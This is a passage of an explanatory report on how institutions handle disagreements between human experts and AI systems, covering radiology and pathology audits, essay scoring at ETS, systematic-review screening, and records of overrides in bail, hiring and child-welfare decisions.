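A hospital can also look for disagreements after doctors have issued their reports. One program extracts the findings from the text of each report, another analyses the images, and an expert reviews the conflicts. Some audits look only for findings the doctor may have missed. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* describes one in which a neuroradiologist reviews only head scans on which the AI detects bleeding that the report does not mention.

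Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, 2024) audited chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals for missed findings. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, 2026) compared reports with AI output on nodules, small spots in the lung that can be early cancers. Two other studies applied the idea to prostate biopsies before the final report went out, one at a laboratory in Puerto Rico (Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues, *Validation and three years of clinical experience*, 2024) and one at hospitals in England (Browning, Colling and colleagues, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, 2026).

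| Audit | Disagreements | Human errors or revised diagnoses | Reviews for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Topff and colleagues | 5,289 of 25,104 (21.1%) | 35 (0.7%) | 151 |
| Chest CT, Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | 546 of 650 (84.0%) | 2 (0.4%) | 273 |
| Head CT, described above | 162 of 4,946 (3.3%) | At least 29 (18%) | 6 or fewer |
| Biopsies called benign, Santa-Rosario and colleagues | 1,733 of 4,385 (39.5%) | 128 (7.4%) | 14 |
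| Biopsies with any diagnosis, Browning and colleagues | 142 of 386 (36.8%) | 21 (15%) | 7 |

The share of disagreements in which the human had erred ranges from under 1% to nearly 20%, so a disagreement alone does not establish how likely the human is to be wrong. That share depends heavily on what the audit counts as a disagreement.

The chest CT audit counted any difference in the number, size or location of nodules. In 206 of the 546 disagreements, the difference could not have affected the patient's care. The radiologists also had the AI's output while writing their reports, so they had a chance to accept its correct findings. Disagreements occurred on 84% of scans, so sending all of those scans to an expert saves little work compared with reviewing every scan.

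In the chest X-ray audit, some disagreements came from the wording of the reports. About 18% of a sample of reports used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the text software could not match to a specific finding. A radiologist employed by the software company dismissed most disagreements at a glance, taking about three seconds each on average. The radiologist referred 47 cases to the hospitals' own radiologists, who confirmed 35 as errors. The review took less than five hours, or under nine minutes per confirmed error, so even 151 reviews per error may be practical. But nobody checked the dismissals, and the company's radiologist had no earlier images for comparison.

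Topff and colleagues also cite Hwang and colleagues' audit of 4,208 chest X-rays that doctors had reported as normal. The AI found relevant missed abnormalities on 103 and raised false alarms on 591, so about seven X-rays would need review for each miss found. The software, the patients and the definition of a relevant miss may all have contributed to the difference from the Dutch result.

An audit that checks disagreements in only one direction finds fewer kinds of error. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of head injuries, experts found three mistakes in the radiology reports, and the AI was right each time. The AI was wrong on 57 other scans, so experts had to review 60 disagreements, or 20 for each human error. Two of the three mistakes were reports of bleeding that was not there. An audit only for missed bleeds would have missed those two and needed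 47 reviews to find the third.

Even within one group of radiologists, the yield depends on the finding. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* gives results for an English hospital trust.

| Finding flagged by the AI but absent from the report | Share confirmed as a miss | Reviews per confirmed miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 46.0% | 2 |
| Widened aorta | 43.2% | 2 |
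| Blood clot in the lung | 11.5% | 9 |
| Lung nodule | 9.2% | 11 |
| Rib fracture | 5.6% | 18 |
| Collapsed lung | 0% | – |

Confirmed misses ranged from 0.02% of scans for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema, which implies disagreement rates of roughly 0.4% to 3.5% across findings. Reviewers confirmed emphysema four times as often as blood clots, but a missed clot can kill within days. The disagreements most likely to involve an error are therefore not always the most important to review.

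### Second readings of prostate biopsies

In the Puerto Rican laboratory, the AI checked every slide after the pathologist had made a diagnosis. It raised alerts on 5.7% of the slides in the benign group, but on 39.5% of the benign cases. A case has about 13 slides, and one alert makes the whole case discordant. A laboratory can therefore report very different disagreement rates for the same work, depending on whether it counts slides or cases.

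The AI also raised alerts on 380 of 1,984 cases that pathologists had placed in the lowest cancer grade, and the pathologists revised 24 of those 380, about one in 16. The pathologist assigned to each case reviewed the alert, occasionally with a colleague. The share of cases revised after an alert ranged from under 1% for one pathologist to over 3.5% for another. Some pathologists may have made more mistakes, or some may have been more willing to change their minds.

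A revised diagnosis may not correct an error. In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, the AI flagged 34 slides that a pathologist had called benign, and none contained a missed cancer. Two reviewers then looked at the flagged areas again, knowing that the AI had marked them as suspicious. In about half of the images, at least one reviewer changed the diagnosis from benign to atypical, meaning abnormal but not clearly cancer. The flag may have drawn attention to a real abnormality or made an ordinary feature look worse.

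In the English study, pathologists locked their reports before seeing the AI's output. Certain disagreements then required a special stain or the opinion of a colleague, who knew both answers. There were 142 required reviews, and pathologists chose to review another 16 cases. The reviews led to 21 changes, 19 of them to the cancer's grade. Only five of the 21 could have affected treatment, about one for every 30 reviews.

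The rules for compulsory review excluded 18 disagreements between the two highest grades because the distinction rarely changes immediate treatment. Even so, a third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long.

One case also shows that knowing an AI will check the case can affect a committed judgment. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering a stain, but recorded the case as benign, expecting the AI to flag the area if it needed more work. The AI did flag it, and the final diagnosis was cancer. Counting this as a cancer the pathologist overlooked would overstate what the AI added.

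### Heart scans

Without a reference test, a disagreement shows even less about who was wrong. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) covers 854 people in a British trial who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart before and during stress from exercise or a drug. Cardiologists and an AI called EchoGo Pro each assessed the scans for coronary artery disease.

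| | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist: disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Cardiologist: no disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Cardiologist: no conclusion | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The human and the AI agreed in 512 of 854 cases (60%), but those 854 include 222 scans that the AI rejected for poor image quality. Where both gave a clear answer, they agreed in 512 of 625 cases (82%). Given how often each called a scan positive, they would have agreed in about 74% of these cases by chance alone. Most of the agreement was on patients without apparent disease.

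The AI and the cardiologists agreed less often on patients with high blood pressure (78%, compared with 86% for those without it) and diabetes (74%, compared with 84%). These patients' scans may be harder to read, and the AI uses only the images, while cardiologists also know the patient's history. But the gap may simply reflect more positive diagnoses in these groups, since the AI disagreed with 67% of the cardiologists' positive diagnoses and only 7% of their negative ones. The study also analyzed each condition separately, although they often occur together.

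If a positive answer from either the cardiologist or the AI were enough for a diagnosis, the share of patients diagnosed would rise from 17.9% to 22.1%, an increase of 36 people. The study had no independent test to show how many of the 36 had the disease. Cardiologists looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall, while the AI estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked, so both answers could be correct in some patients. The cardiologists also received the AI's reports during the trial, so some of their diagnoses may not have been committed judgments.

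In a separate survey, 61 UK cardiologists said how they would respond to a disagreement with an AI. On average, they would need to be 69% confident in their own diagnosis of disease to take no further action when the AI found none, and 65% confident in their own finding of no disease when the AI found some. Most would order more tests, ask a colleague or review the patient's records. For cardiologists who had diagnosed disease, each additional point of trust in AI on a five-point scale raised the required confidence by about eight percentage points. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that frequent disagreements could lead to a lot of extra testing.

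### Mathematical proofs

Proof grading has a reference answer, but experts can still disagree about how much a gap in the argument matters. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive AI models grade 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems that human experts had already graded from 0 to 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. When all three models had to pass a proof for it to pass, their verdict differed from the humans' on 121 proofs. The models passed 45 that the humans had failed and failed 76 that the humans had passed.

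A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier grade. Its grade matched the AI judges' in 18 cases and the human grader's in 22. The sample overrepresented the 45 proofs that only the AI judges had passed, relative to the other 76. Correcting for this raises the judges' share from 45% to about 48%, so knowing that a proof was disputed barely helped predict whose grade GPT-5.5 would match.

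The disputed proofs seem to have been harder to grade. On a sample of 200 ordinary proofs, two other strong models disagreed with the human graders only about 15% of the time. But GPT-5.5 may share weaknesses with the AI judges, so its agreement with them doesn't prove the human graders wrong.

Many of the disputes came from the grading scale. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while human graders could also give partial credit. Of the 45 proofs that only the AI judges passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. An AI judge that rated such a proof mostly right had to give it a 1 or a 6, and a 6 created a disagreement about whether it passed. Changing the scale might remove many of these disputes with less work than reviewing them.

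### Is disagreement the best reason for a review?

A review is worth more when the current answer is likely to be wrong, the reviewer is likely to correct it and the correction matters. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the AI alone flagged 675, of which 17 were positive, and the human alone flagged 472, of which 12 were positive. Suppose the human's answer stands unless the arbitrator from that example reviews the case. The table shows the net benefit of 100 reviews, measured in false alarms avoided.

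| Harm of a missed positive, in false alarms | Reviewing flags from the human only | Reviewing flags from the AI only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72 | 51 |
| 60 | 57 | 111 |

A programme short of arbitrators should start with the human's flags if a missed positive does 30 times as much harm as a false alarm, and with the AI's flags if it does 60 times as much. The disagreements are the same at both ratios, so their number cannot determine which to review first. Real flags can also differ in how often they are right, as the Stockholm counts showed.

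Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested a related question using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. An AI scored ten aspects of each paper, such as its originality and clarity. The researchers then asked which aspects a human should also judge in order to predict the paper's average reviewer score most accurately. Under their simplest model, the value of a human judgment on one aspect is

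value = β² × V.

V is the variation in human judgments that the AI's scores do not explain, and β measures how strongly that unexplained part predicts the final score.

This differs from choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement. Suppose the AI always rates clarity 0.3 points higher than people do. The disagreement is large, but subtracting 0.3 gives the human answer, so there is no need to ask anyone. But if the AI gives almost every paper the same score for evidence while human scores vary widely, asking a human adds information even if the average gap is smaller.

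With two human judgments per paper, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than Tan and colleagues' rule did. Choosing at random did about as badly. With three judgments, the average error under their rule was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten human judgments. On these papers, the rule almost always chose the same three aspects: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance.

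The study by Tan and colleagues is good evidence against assuming that the largest disagreement deserves the most attention, but it does not show that observed disagreements are useless. They selected aspects within a paper rather than whole cases, and they had to predict disagreements before any human had answered. They also used an AI to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, which probably made the results look better than they would be in practice.

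### Using the AI's uncertainty instead

An institution can also send a case for review because the AI's confidence is low. Unlike disagreement, low confidence can be detected before a human has judged the case, so it can help decide which cases need a human at all.

Disagreement and AI uncertainty flag different cases for review. If the AI confidently clears a mammogram that the radiologist finds suspicious, only disagreement triggers a review. If both clear it but the AI's score is just below the threshold, only uncertainty triggers one.

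Disagreement among AI judges can identify doubtful cases without a human answer. Grayzel's totals imply that human graders passed about 85% of the proofs that all three AI models passed, but only about 43% of those that exactly two passed. A single model's stated confidence can be much less informative, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of mammography software that sorted its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group, for which it recommended that radiologists rely on their own judgment. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with ordinary AI output and 61.7% without AI, and specificity did not differ significantly. The researchers called for larger studies. The test did not compare uncertainty with disagreement as a reason to send a case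 to another reader.

When the human and the AI confidently make the same error, neither disagreement nor low confidence marks the case for review, so only a review of unmarked cases can find it. Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random sample, because an AI can repeat the same mistake across many cases. If 1% of agreed answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 1,000 reviews. The reviewers must also be able to recognise errors that the original reader and the AI both missed.

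## Records from essay scoring and document screening

A testing programme can check an essay's mark only against the judgment of other trained readers, whereas doctors can check a mammogram reading against a biopsy or years of follow-up. When a person and a machine give an essay different marks, the programme can only ask which is closer to the mark a larger group of readers would have given.

The two kinds of error are also about equally harmful. A mark that is too low may deprive the writer of a university place, and one that is too high may give the place to a weaker applicant. A programme therefore has no general reason to favour the higher mark the way believe-the-positive favours recall, so averaging the two marks is a natural choice.

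### Two ways to use a machine mark

The longest record comes from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Each test taker writes two essays, one on a general issue and one assessing an argument, and trained readers mark them on a six-point scale. Two people used to mark every essay. In 2008 ETS added e-rater, software that measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and weights them to predict the human mark (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014, *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*).

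A programme can use the machine mark to check the human mark, or it can average the two. Either way, it sets a tolerance, the largest gap between the marks that it will accept without a second human marker. If the gap is within the tolerance, the score is the human mark in the checking design and the mean of the human and machine marks in the averaging design. If the gap is larger, both designs bring in a second person and average the two human marks.

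Suppose one person gives an essay a 4 and a second person would give it a 3. The table uses a tolerance of half a point for the check, which ETS chose, and a tolerance of one point for the average, which is invented.

| Machine mark | Gap | Score with the machine as a check | Score with the machine in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.5, after a second human mark | 3.6 |
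| 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.5, after a second human mark | 3.5, after a second human mark |

With a machine mark of 3.2, the two designs produce nearly the same score, but only the check needs a second reader. The difference may not affect the test taker's reported score, because the GRE averaged the scores for the two essays and rounded up to the nearest half point. If the other essay scored 4, every entry in the table would lead to a reported score of 4.0.

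### Agreement with a separate human standard

To compare the designs, ETS needed a standard that did not depend on the marks being tested. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The standard was each person's score from one sitting, based on at least four human marks. The researchers then calculated how often different ways of marking the other sitting came close to that score.

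| Marks for each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check required a second human mark about 15% of the time and achieved about 70% of the improvement in half-point agreement that a second reader on every essay would have produced. Averaging did slightly better than using two human readers. People write better on some days than others, so no method could have matched the standard every time.

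ETS later tested e-rater on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, and the check required more human marking. Wendler and Bridgeman report that with a half-point tolerance, 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need a second human mark. (Human marks are whole numbers, so in effect e-rater's mark must round to the human's.) Compared with using two readers for every essay, the check would save 27% to 30% of human marks, not counting any third marks. Monaghan and Bridgeman do not give the tolerance behind their 15%, but it was presumably wider.

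On issue essays, e-rater's scores agreed with a human reader's more closely than two human readers' scores agreed with each other. Software trained on thousands of human marks predicts something like the average reader's mark, without any one reader's lapses and moods. It can be consistent and still miss things that every human reader would notice, so the closer agreement doesn't make e-rater the better judge of writing.

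### Differences between groups of test takers

ETS chose the half-point tolerance for fairness. Two human readers could differ by a full point before ETS called in a third, but with e-rater, only the half-point limit kept the score differences for every group within ETS's standards.

The largest difference between e-rater and human scores was for test takers from mainland China. In a sample of their issue essays, e-rater's scores averaged 3.74 and human readers' scores averaged 3.29. The difference was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, who share the language. The researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorise long passages of correct but generic English, which e-rater rewarded and human readers marked down. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where a memorised passage is harder to fit in. E-rater scored African American test takers lower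 than human readers did on argument essays, with averages of about 3.1 and 3.3.

If ETS had averaged the marks for every essay, half of each gap would have entered the scores, raising the issue scores of test takers from mainland China by about 0.2 points. This was a main reason ETS chose the check. Overall agreement with a human standard, as in the 2005 study, can improve while one group's scores become less fair.

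A machine check still has some influence on final scores, because it corrects human errors less often when they match the machine's bias. Suppose an essay deserves 3, but e-rater gives it 4 because of a memorised passage. If a reader also gives it 4, the mistake stands, while a correct 3 triggers a second mark. In ETS's simulation, however, the remaining differences between groups were too small to cause concern.

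Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested e-rater as a check on human marks by deliberately biasing it, as if ETS had trained it on weaker test takers. The need for further human marks rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the overall writing score improved, probably because a biased check sends more essays to a second person. Bias in the check therefore makes marking more expensive, whereas averaging the machine's mark with the human's would pass some of the bias into test takers' scores.

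### Current practice

These results describe older software and, for the GRE, probably an older rule. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating scores and argued for replacing the check with a combined human and machine score. The GRE now uses the averaging design, according to two test-preparation sources, Inspira Advantage (2026) and PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*. ETS analysts also review all GRE essays with software that detects similar texts, which addresses the memorised passages more directly than a tolerance can.

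ETS has gone further with the TOEFL, its test of English as a foreign language. According to the specialist blog TOEFL Resources, a person and a machine traditionally both marked every response. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) explains that the company's own AI engine has scored the writing and speaking tasks since January 2026. In *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, Manna (2025) writes that human raters score responses for which the engine's confidence is low and regularly review a random sample. Manna also writes that several raters score each test taker's responses, so the share that people still mark is unclear.

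When the engine scores an essay alone, there is no human judgment for it to disagree with. Essays go to a person because the engine's confidence is low, and only the random sample can expose errors it makes with high confidence. Such errors were easy to provoke in early versions of e-rater. ETS invited writing experts to write essays that it would score too high, and they succeeded with 26 of 30, often by repeating paragraphs. ETS then programmed e-rater to send repetitive essays straight to human readers.

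Manna says the new engine learns from human marks how to weight features such as sentence variety, coherence and grammatical errors, much as e-rater did. It is not a general-purpose language model that grades from written instructions.

Its accuracy figures need some care. For writing, the engine's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of two human ratings, while the two human ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. But an average of two ratings is more reliable than a single one, so it is easier to match. If any two raters correlate at r, a third should correlate with their average at

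r × √(2 / (1 + r)),

which is 0.88 for writing. The engine was therefore slightly worse than another human rater would have been. For speaking, the same calculation gives 0.97 for another rater, compared with 0.89 for the engine. Correlation also ignores any constant gap, so an engine that gave everyone half a point too much would look just as good.

*Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026) lists the new scoring system among several reasons not to treat new and old TOEFL scores as equivalent. The report comes from IELTS, a competing test.

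### AI as the second screener of abstracts

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question. Researchers search databases, screen the titles and abstracts (short summaries) of the results, and read the full text of whatever remains. Two people commonly screen each record independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. In the AI design closest to this practice, an AI replaces one of the two screeners.

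Errors here have consequences closer to those in medical screening. Someone has to read the full text of a record kept by mistake, but a relevant study that both screeners drop is left out of the review. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes the same choice between believe-the-positive, which finds more relevant studies, and believe-the-negative, which leaves fewer irrelevant ones to read.

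*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) compared a model's screening decisions with human ones. The model excluded 8.82% of the studies that people had included and kept 13.62% of those they had excluded. The effect of these errors depends on the model's place in the screening process. The review would lose that 8.82% if the model screened first and people read only what it kept, but if a person also screened every abstract, the errors would show up as disagreements that someone could resolve.

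At those rates, a search that returned 5,000 abstracts, 250 of them relevant, would produce about 670 conflicts. If screening an abstract takes one minute and settling a conflict takes five, replacing the second person with the AI saves 83 hours of screening, and settling the conflicts takes 56. The net saving is at least 27 hours, since two people would also have had conflicts to settle. The team could also skip the discussion and read the full text of every disputed record, which would settle the conflict anyway.

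Another tool produced a similar number of conflicts. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, an AI screener kept 251 of 1,307 records, while the original human reviewers had kept 89. Even if the AI kept all 89 of those, the two would still have disagreed on 162 records, or 12%.

Some of the AI's apparent misses are harmless. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, kept between 58% and 100% of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage, depending on the batch. But it kept every study that the reviewers included after reading the full text. People had kept the records it missed as a precaution and later rejected them. The simulated workload fell by 65% to 85%. A saving that large is possible only if many abstracts are never read by a person, because having one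 person screen them all would save at most half of the readings.

All these figures treat the human decisions as correct, so a relevant study that only the AI kept counts as a false alarm, as it does in screening replays with short follow-up. Catching such studies is the main reason to have a second screener. To measure this benefit, someone has to settle the conflicts without assuming that the first screener was right.

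Newer models may cause no more conflicts than a second person would. *ReviewPilot* (2026) compared a system running on gpt-6-luna with two people who screened the same records without seeing its output. On 87 biomedical records, the system agreed with each person more closely than they agreed with each other, after allowing for chance. On 90 records about human–computer interaction, it agreed with one person more closely than the two people agreed with each other, but less closely with the other person. These samples are small, and agreement with people does not show that the system finds studies that people miss.

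Review teams already use several versions of the procedure. For *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026), eight reviewers divided up the full texts, the AI tool Elicit applied the same criteria, and selected reviewers discussed any discrepancies. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 alongside two human reviewers. This design doesn't reduce the reviewers' reading, but it could catch studies that both of them would exclude.

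Other teams bring in people mainly when models disagree. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026) proposes automating decisions only where three models agree, after people have screened 10% to 20% of the records to test the method. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), two models screened the abstracts, and people decided on disagreements and borderline cases, keeping 80 of 303 records. In these workflows, as with the new TOEFL, there is usually no committed human judgment to compare with the AI's.

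### When adjudicators see the first answers

In many reviews, the original screeners settle conflicts themselves, already knowing each other's answers. A study of grant records shows why the outcome should not count as a further independent judgment. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) set out to estimate how much private research funding US universities received, using short descriptions in tax filings. Four automated methods (a set of coded rules and three language models) labelled every description, and three people independently labelled a sample of 651.

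The three people disagreed on whether 152 of the descriptions named research, and later settled these together. They saw their own first labels in shuffled order but none of the machine output, so the conflicts were between people. All 152 decisions were unanimous. Of the 84 texts that only one of them had first called research, they now called 46 research, overturning the original majority.

Koomullil uses the agreed labels as the reference but describes them as "not a fourth independent reading". The same readers made them while able to see the first labels, so their unanimity may reflect persuasion or a wish to agree as much as better judgment. Research funding comes to $13.49 billion under the agreed labels, $2.20 billion more than under the first reader's labels alone. To get an independent reading, a programme would have to give the disputed texts to someone who had seen neither the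 labels nor the discussion.

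## Records of overrides and who answers for them

An override improves a decision only when the person is right and the AI is wrong. To find out how often that happens, an institution has to record more than its final decisions.

### What an override log should contain

| Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Committed judgment and its time | Whether the person disagreed with the AI from the start, and whether the judgment really came first |
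| AI output as displayed, with the software version and threshold | What the person was responding to |
| Final decision and who made it | Whether the person kept or changed the first answer |
| Reason | Whether some kinds of override turn out better than others |
| Later outcome | Who was right |

Suppose two radiologists each judge 1,000 mammograms before seeing the AI's answers, and neither changes an answer that the AI shares.

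| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI from the start | 900 | 800 |
| Disagreed, then adopted the AI's answer | 10 | 110 |
| Disagreed and overrode the AI | 90 | 90 |

If the hospital kept only the final decisions, an auditor could not tell which cases the radiologist and the AI had disagreed on. If it also kept the AI's outputs, the auditor would see the same number of overrides, 90, for each radiologist. The committed judgments show that A switched to the AI's answer in 10% of disagreements and B in 55%. B may be too deferential or may make more mistakes that need correcting, and the auditor needs the case outcomes to tell which.

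The log should store the AI's output exactly as the person saw it. Rerunning the software later can give a different answer if the hospital has since updated it, changed its threshold or corrected the patient's data.

### The missing-outcome problem

Sometimes nobody can record whether an override was right. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one finds out whether that person would have offended if released. The problem is milder in cancer screening, because missed cancers usually come to light later.

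*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

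A simple comparison of outcomes would be misleading. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it, but the judges may have picked the safest people from a high-risk group. Defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice have no outcomes to compare. Depending on what the researchers assumed about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

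The court's rota made a better estimate possible. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, it was almost a matter of chance which judge heard the case, so the judges received similar mixes of defendants. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below a certain cut-off. If the algorithm released exactly this group, its misconduct rate would be the group's average risk.
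2. Estimate that risk by comparing judges who released different shares of the group. In an invented example, judges who release 85% of the group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 13.5%.
3. Compare this figure with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases the same number of defendants overall.

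The third step holds the release rate fixed, so a judge does not count as less accurate just for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and 10% did better. Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though the standard error is 14 percentage points.

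The comparison with random release can be misleading because it covers only released defendants. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate in that group from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so about 132 of every 1,000 defendants committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would raise that number to 147.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

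Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, so the differences were not just luck. But judges averaged only about 610 cases each, which made the estimates too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. A hospital auditing one radiologist has the same difficulty. If the radiologist is right in 60% of overrides, the hospital needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing that the radiologist is right more than half the time.

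The result may not apply to people who know much more about a case than the AI does. These judges generally decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. They relied on a written report that listed every risk factor the algorithm used and some other information, such as a description of the charges.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Employers have a similar gap in their records because a rejected applicant never starts work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed just over 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

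Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one instead of the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that applicant pool. Suppose three green (higher-rated) and two yellow (lower-rated) applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of two green ones, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The exception rate averaged 22% across nearly 3,700 pools.

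Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. Some firms also recorded output per hour, and their data showed no sign that overruling the test brought in more productive workers. If managers had overruled it only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

The firms' records did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data show an exception that the manager never chose to make. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this, but a log of each decision would have avoided the problem. They also lacked near-random assignment of cases, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed from the others in ways the data do not show. Even if exceptions turned out poorly on average, some may have been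 good decisions.

### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unusual test of how people respond to a wrong score. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from county records. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss calls with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home.

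Faulty database queries sometimes fed the wrong information into the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports.

Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second. Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

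The workers apparently did not know that the tool was faulty. They had heard the call and could look up the county's records, so they could recognise a high-risk case whatever score the tool showed. The study is good evidence for giving people information that does not come through the AI. It is weaker evidence that overrides are accurate in general, because De-Arteaga and colleagues, unlike the bail study's comparison for judges, did not compare the workers with the tool at the same rate of investigation. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and workers showed little sign of resisting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

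The researchers could do this analysis only because the county had kept the scores that workers actually saw. They could not reproduce the fault afterwards.

In all three settings, people usually saw the algorithm's output before deciding. The records therefore show the quality of their overrides, but not the effect of committing to a judgment beforehand. If a judge wanted to detain someone but followed a recommendation to release, the records don't show the disagreement. This probably happened often, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Researchers can count such changes of mind in experiments on revision, but few of these experiments involve decisions with real consequences.

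### When giving a reason becomes a formality

Drug-safety alerts show how requiring a reason for each override can produce records of little value. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors override most of these alerts, often because they already know about the problem and consider the risk acceptable. If a doctor overrides 36 alerts in a day and spends 20 seconds explaining each override, that takes 12 minutes. Choosing the first option on a menu takes a second or two, but an auditor then learns almost nothing about why the doctor disagreed.

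A sincere reason can also be too broad to be useful. In the bail study, the officers who prepared reports for the judges could note factors that supported overriding the algorithm. They did so in about 10% of cases, and in nearly 8% they cited a threat to the community. When most of the reasons given fall into one category, an auditor cannot use the category to separate good overrides from bad ones.

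Reasons are more useful when someone else can check them. Reviewers in Aberdeen often dismissed an AI flag because the marked area had not changed since the last mammogram, which another radiologist can confirm by comparing the two images. An institution could ask for reasons only when an override is rare or especially risky, so people have time to give a proper answer.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

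A record of a disagreement can become evidence in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might respond. In the experiment, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. The table shows the share who held the radiologist liable.

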